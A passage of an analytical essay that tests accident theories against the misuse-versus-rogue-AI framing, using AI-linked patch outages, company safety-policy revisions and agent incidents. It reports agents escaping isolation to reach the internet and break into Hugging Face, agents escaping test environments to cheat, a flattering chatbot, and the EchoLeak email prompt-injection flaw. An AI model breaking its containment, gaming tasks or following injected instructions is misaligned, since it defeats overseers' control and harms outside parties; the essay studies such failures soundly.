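The link between AI and these outages is plausible, and probably real for the NSA, but the public evidence does not establish it. If the link is real, the AI correctly identified flaws, and the damage came from people trying to fix them quickly. Such outages would count as unintended harm to which AI contributed indirectly, and a database limited to AI malfunctions would omit them.

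### Whether the disruption is worth it

The amount of patching has grown. Forlini cites a report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Goldstein (2026) reports in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November.

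Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who has also run technology for the city of Chicago, used to wait before installing a patch so that other organisations would find out whether it broke anything. Attackers now exploit some known flaws within days, so he thinks waiting has become too risky for companies. If everyone installs a patch at once, no one can learn from another organisation's problems with it. The pressure comes from attackers more than from business rivals, but the choice is of the same kind as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team gives up some safety because of what others might do.

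Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defends the rush. He accepts that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, but he sees this as a phase companies must go through to make their software safer. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. On this view, losing online banking for a few hours is acceptable if it keeps criminals out of people's accounts.

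Some invented figures show how quickly the price could rise. Suppose a bank installs 100 patches a month and one patch in 2,000 causes an outage:

| Patches a month | Share that cause an outage | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | One every 20 months |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | One every two months |
| 1,000, with less testing | 1 in 1,000 | One a month |

A bank might reasonably accept a short outage every month to prevent a single large theft. But its realistic alternative is usually to patch a little later, after more testing, rather than never. A week's delay could be disastrous if attackers are already using the flaw, but would do very little harm if outsiders cannot reach the system. Steinhauer's argument is convincing in the first case and much weaker in the second, so a good deal depends on whether overworked staff can tell the two kinds of flaw apart.

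That may be difficult with the information they have. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The AI may not have that information either. The engineer at the online shop had the same problem. Shah sells AI products to businesses, so he has some interest in blaming how companies use AI rather than the AI. But his description fits the NSA and bank outages if the account from Warner's office is true.

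Steinhauer expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their older software. That requires companies to fix old flaws faster than they add new ones, which will be harder if coding agents greatly increase the amount of software they produce. Goldstein expects the number to keep climbing as AI searches more systems, and wants boards to spend as much on stability and security as on new technology. Goldstein also wants boards to judge technology managers on both how much AI they adopt and whether the company's systems stay up. Clayton warned the public to expect further disruption from upgrades (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

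## Which framework better predicts the incidents so far

The investigations and incidents above allow a rough test of accident theory against the split between misuse and rogue AI. Some researchers applied accident theory to AI before most of these events, so part of the test does not depend on hindsight.

### Early applications of accident theory

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on research on high reliability to argue that people always deploy an AI system within some organisation, and that in dangerous work the people and the AI together must be highly reliable. He concluded that an organisation that cannot achieve this should not deploy the AI. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales had tried at 15 public events. The police caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451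 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alarm, but that an officer with a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed.

Dietterich's advice implies that harm will come where the person in charge has too little time or information to check the machine. That fits the case of engineers who approve software patches without seeing which systems the patches affect. He also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and to halt the work when they detected it. Perrow's doubts about extra safeguards apply here, since such a system could stop the wrong work or miss the real danger.

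*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns Perrow's two axes into a scoring system. An analyst rates how tightly an AI system is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are, then reads the risk of an accident from a grid. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, gets the worst rating because social networks are both fast and complex. The rating shows how far trouble could spread but not who would start it, so it doesn't identify Tay as a case of misuse, which it was under the test in the first section.

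Their estimates of possible damage were less successful. They asked how much harm an attacker who controlled the system could do, and used the answer as an upper limit for accidents. For a robot vacuum cleaner, they estimated a few hundred dollars. Imagining an attacker had not led them to consider an accident reported in a footnote, in which a similar machine caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

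*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator would need to know about how developers built an agent, the situation it was working in, and how it handled the task. One of its cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could have extracted confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, but researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for its user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Only logs and the model's written reasoning could help settle that, and public incident databases contain neither, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule.

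In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) looked for lessons that AI developers have not learned from past disasters. Unlike Perrow, they argue that people usually knew about the danger beforehand and failed to act. They blame poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, hostility to bad news, the mistaken belief that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of leaving hard decisions to operators who then take the blame. One example is a model that allocated extra medical care in the United States, using past spending to estimate how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been worried about bias.

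Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, because they think harm arises from how parts of a real system interact. This approach is a sensible way to study the Uber crash, in which they think the driver took blame that belonged to a larger system. It is less suited to agents that recognise an action as unauthorised and take it anyway.

### Normalised deviance in AI companies

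Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply accident theory to the companies that build AI. They argue that these companies are prone to the drift Vaughan found at NASA, and that a company can complete every safety procedure and still end in disaster. They describe four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Main historical example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
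|---|---|---|
| Production pressure, which forces people who urge caution to prove their case | Challenger | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance, when people treat a lack of disasters as proof of safety | Challenger | A model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, which makes it harder to demand more of the next one |
| Structural secrecy, when the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
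| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The 737 MAX shows how commercial pressure can work through official safety procedures. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and spared airlines costly simulator training. The modified 737's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first meant MCAS to act only in rare situations. It later gave the software more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also cited the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about key differences.

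The American aviation regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. The pilots could not regain control, and everyone on board died.

AI companies match some parts of this pattern better than others. The FAA's independence eroded over decades of cooperation with Boeing, whereas government oversight of AI has barely begun, and laws in Europe and California have recently added to it. Weak oversight of AI is a problem, but it isn't the result of erosion. Structural secrecy fits AI companies better, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in show.

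Writers can explain the same accident differently. Barkett and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island partly to a culture of informal workarounds, while Perrow blamed the plant's design.

Barkett and colleagues do not claim to have proved their case. They concede that the departures of safety researchers and the changes in safety policies would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that the full record of drift exists only after the disaster. They also accept that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

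### Whether safety policies follow safety news or competitors

Leading AI companies publish policies that set out how capable a model must be before it needs stronger precautions, and their revisions to these policies provide a partial test of the two frameworks. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive.

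*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive policies from seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. The changes to existing commitments fit normalisation, but Zhu did not record what prompted each one, and a company might drop a commitment because it turned out not to work. Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policies, and Zhu was the only person who coded changes by hand.

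Zhu found that companies' own summaries failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Structural secrecy could explain gaps in the summaries, but not why the gaps favour the company. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that present themselves to outsiders as better than they are in practice, though he does not infer that anyone intended this.

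Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026 is a difficult case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development if it could not adequately protect against the next level of capability. The new version dropped this commitment. Zhu counted 56 commitments that the new version weakened, removed or relocated, 4 that it strengthened and 26 that it added.

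Anthropic (2026) attributed the revision partly to ambiguous test results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and precautions that might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The ambiguous results were new safety information, but by themselves they were a reason for more caution. The other reasons concern what governments and rivals do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made little sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". By this measure, the revision followed competition more than safety news.

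It is still a poor example of normalised deviance. Engineers at NASA did not notice how far their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced the main change and defended it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says the policy had always allowed such a revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. The change looks more like the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which teams knowingly give up safety because of what others might do.

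OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its policy that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Zhu counted 30 commitments that this version weakened, removed or relocated, and 2 that it strengthened.

In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training, alongside the stricter isolation and monitoring that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company denies that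 it was reacting to the Hugging Face break-in specifically. The denial hardly affects this test, because the evidence about Astra was also safety information.

This looks like learning, but drift theory also predicts that a company will tighten its rules after an accident, as Uber did after Elaine Herzberg's death. Tighter rules before any harm would be better evidence of learning. The Astra finding might have led to the tighter rules by itself, but it came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so nobody can separate their effects. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded that team in late July, but OpenAI denies doing so.

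Applying the test to more revisions requires accounting for how often AI companies release models. If important releases came at random about once every three weeks, roughly three-quarters of all dates would fall within 30 days after one, so most revisions would seem to follow a competitor's move, whatever had prompted them. Written policies are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

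### Scoring the cases

The table below shows what someone relying on each framework could have identified before the event: how the harm would happen, the weak point in the safeguards, or the warning signs. It omits the outages of November 2026 because the grounding of flights involved no AI, though it would fit Perrow's theory well, and nobody has fully explained the others.

| Case | Normal accidents | High reliability | Drift | STAMP | Two-way split |
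|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Route, weak point | None | None | Route, weak point | None |
| Uber crash | None | Weak point, signs | Route, weak point, signs | Route, weak point | None |
| Robodebt | None | Weak point, signs | Route, weak point | Route, weak point | None |
| GPT-4o update | Route | Weak point, signs | None | Route, weak point | None |
| Amazon outage | None | Unclear | Unclear | Route, weak point | None |
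| Hugging Face break-in | Weak point | Weak point, signs | Signs | Weak point | Route, weak point, signs |
| AISI exercise | None | Weak point | None | Weak point | Route, if the model knew its targets were real |

STAMP has the most entries, 12 out of a possible 21, but that count overstates its predictive success because the model can describe almost any accident. The incidents could have contradicted Leveson's narrower claim that accidents often happen while every part works as its designers specified, but it holds for the Flash Crash, Uber's software, Robodebt and the tests of GPT-4o.

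High-reliability research did best at predicting warning signs. In four cases (Uber, Robodebt, GPT-4o and Hugging Face), someone inside the organisation had noticed a problem and the organisation carried on. The research is much less useful for predicting how harm will come about, and nothing in it would have led anyone to expect a chatbot that flattered its users. For Amazon, the public record shows pressure to use the coding agent, but not whether staff had noticed near misses or whether a check had weakened.

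Perrow's theory explains the Flash Crash well and Robodebt badly. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the government had four years to correct it. Perrow never claimed that simple systems were harmless, but his theory would not have led anyone to look for harm in them. He also expected warnings to make sense only in hindsight, but in these cases several people understood them at the time.

Some of the entries for the two-way split are open to dispute:

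- Someone who was watching for market manipulators before the Flash Crash might have caught Navinder Sarao. But he had used his program on hundreds of other days without a crash, so catching him would not have revealed how the trading programs could react to one another.
- By the last year of Robodebt, officials were close to causing harm knowingly. The useful warnings, though, were legal opinions and tribunal rulings, which a search for hostile acts would have missed.
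- Shah and colleagues count a chatbot's flattery as misalignment, so on their definition the split did cover the GPT-4o update. In practice, OpenAI's release-blocking tests mostly looked for malicious users.

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest success for the split. OpenAI isolated its agents because they might do something dangerous, and the isolation failed. The agents' unauthorised messages were an early warning sign. Perrow's theory predicts the weak point, because one shared service connected agents that were supposed to work separately.

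Drift gets more credit. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its policy required for another model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. If the critics were right, this was an early waiver of the kind Vaughan described. But no public record shows that the July tests once had stronger protection, so drift gets no credit for predicting the route or the weak point.

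Across the seven cases, accident research was more useful than the split between misuse and deliberate rebellion for identifying where safeguards were weak and what people could have noticed.

### What the two-way split predicts better

In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found malicious intent in only 8. Two of those involved programs competing in a video game and on Wikipedia, so people had meant harm in about six. Only one involved AI-generated video and audio. The MIT AI Risk Repository now classes about half of all incidents as intentional, and systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half. The two counts' different methods are unlikely to explain so large a change, though the press may also prefer stories about deepfakes.

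None of the accident theories gave any reason to expect voice-cloning fraud, because they describe people who are trying to run something safely, which fraudsters are not doing. Someone thinking in terms of misuse would ask who could profit from a cheap copy of another person's voice, and would think of fraud almost immediately.

The rogue AI framework has also gained support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. Anthropic also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Some of these agents may not have known they were breaking a rule. Still, thinking about rogue AI would lead someone to expect a capable system to look for ways around its limits, and studying mechanical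 failures, such as those of valves and O-rings, would not.

The two approaches can work together. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, much as accident investigators do, investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. It also wants them to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to loss of control over AI before any accident has happened, though it does not compare the results with those of other methods.

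### Objections to the comparison

People chose these cases partly because someone had investigated them, and an inquiry that can demand internal records is likely to find ignored warnings. A voice-cloning fraud usually leads to a police report at most. Barkett and colleagues concede that they also chose disasters for the available records, which show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

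OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). What outsiders know about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Most of the seven cases were also included because nobody seemed to have intended the harm, so the two-way split had little chance of doing well. This selection rules out any claim that accident theory covers more incidents, but not the narrower claim that accident research is a good guide to where the safeguards failed when an organisation's own system causes harm.

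Hindsight is a more serious difficulty, because almost every large organisation has ignored a warning at some time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI projects cause serious harm, and staff had raised unheeded warnings in 9 of those 10. If staff had also raised unheeded warnings in 594 of the other 990, then 9 of the 603 projects with such warnings would have caused harm. That is 1.5 per cent, only slightly above the 1 per cent for all projects. Nobody has the real figures for AI companies. The warnings in the table are dated before the harm, so investigators did not invent their importance afterwards, but there are no matching records from companies where nothing went wrong. Having four accident theories to choose from also makes it easier for an analyst to find one that fits.

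Forecasts avoid this problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicted in August that some companies would let AI agents respond first to technical failures, and that this would usually go well. He expects that agents will eventually meet a problem they can't solve, make it worse, and only then involve people, who may have to fight the agents for control while they work out what happened. If the employees' account of the Amazon outage is right, an agent had already made a problem worse by trying to fix it, so that part of the forecast is not very bold. A struggle for control between engineers and their agents would be much stronger support.

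A defender of the two-way split could reply that it was always about catastrophes, so everyday incidents are the wrong test. This is partly fair, since a pizza recipe that includes glue is little evidence about extinction. But excluding everyday incidents also weakens the best evidence for the split, because most fraud is an everyday harm too. Some writers on catastrophe also include accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats them separately from misuse and misalignment. It says testing and staged release should reduce accidents significantly when developers use them properly, but that AI developers often prefer to "move fast and break things".

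The last objection is that small incidents may not predict large ones. BP's declining rate of personal injuries did not indicate the risk of an explosion at Texas City, because falls and explosions have different causes. Similarly, a rise in voice-cloning scams is little evidence of whether someone could use AI to build a weapon, which would take different people, skills and materials.

A small incident is a better guide to future harm when the same mechanism could do more damage next time. OpenAI used user approval both to train GPT-4o and to judge it, which could hide a much worse fault as long as people liked the answers. In late May 2026, an agent got onto the internet through a service meant only for installing software, and no outsider was harmed. In July, agents reached the internet through the same service and then broke into Hugging Face.
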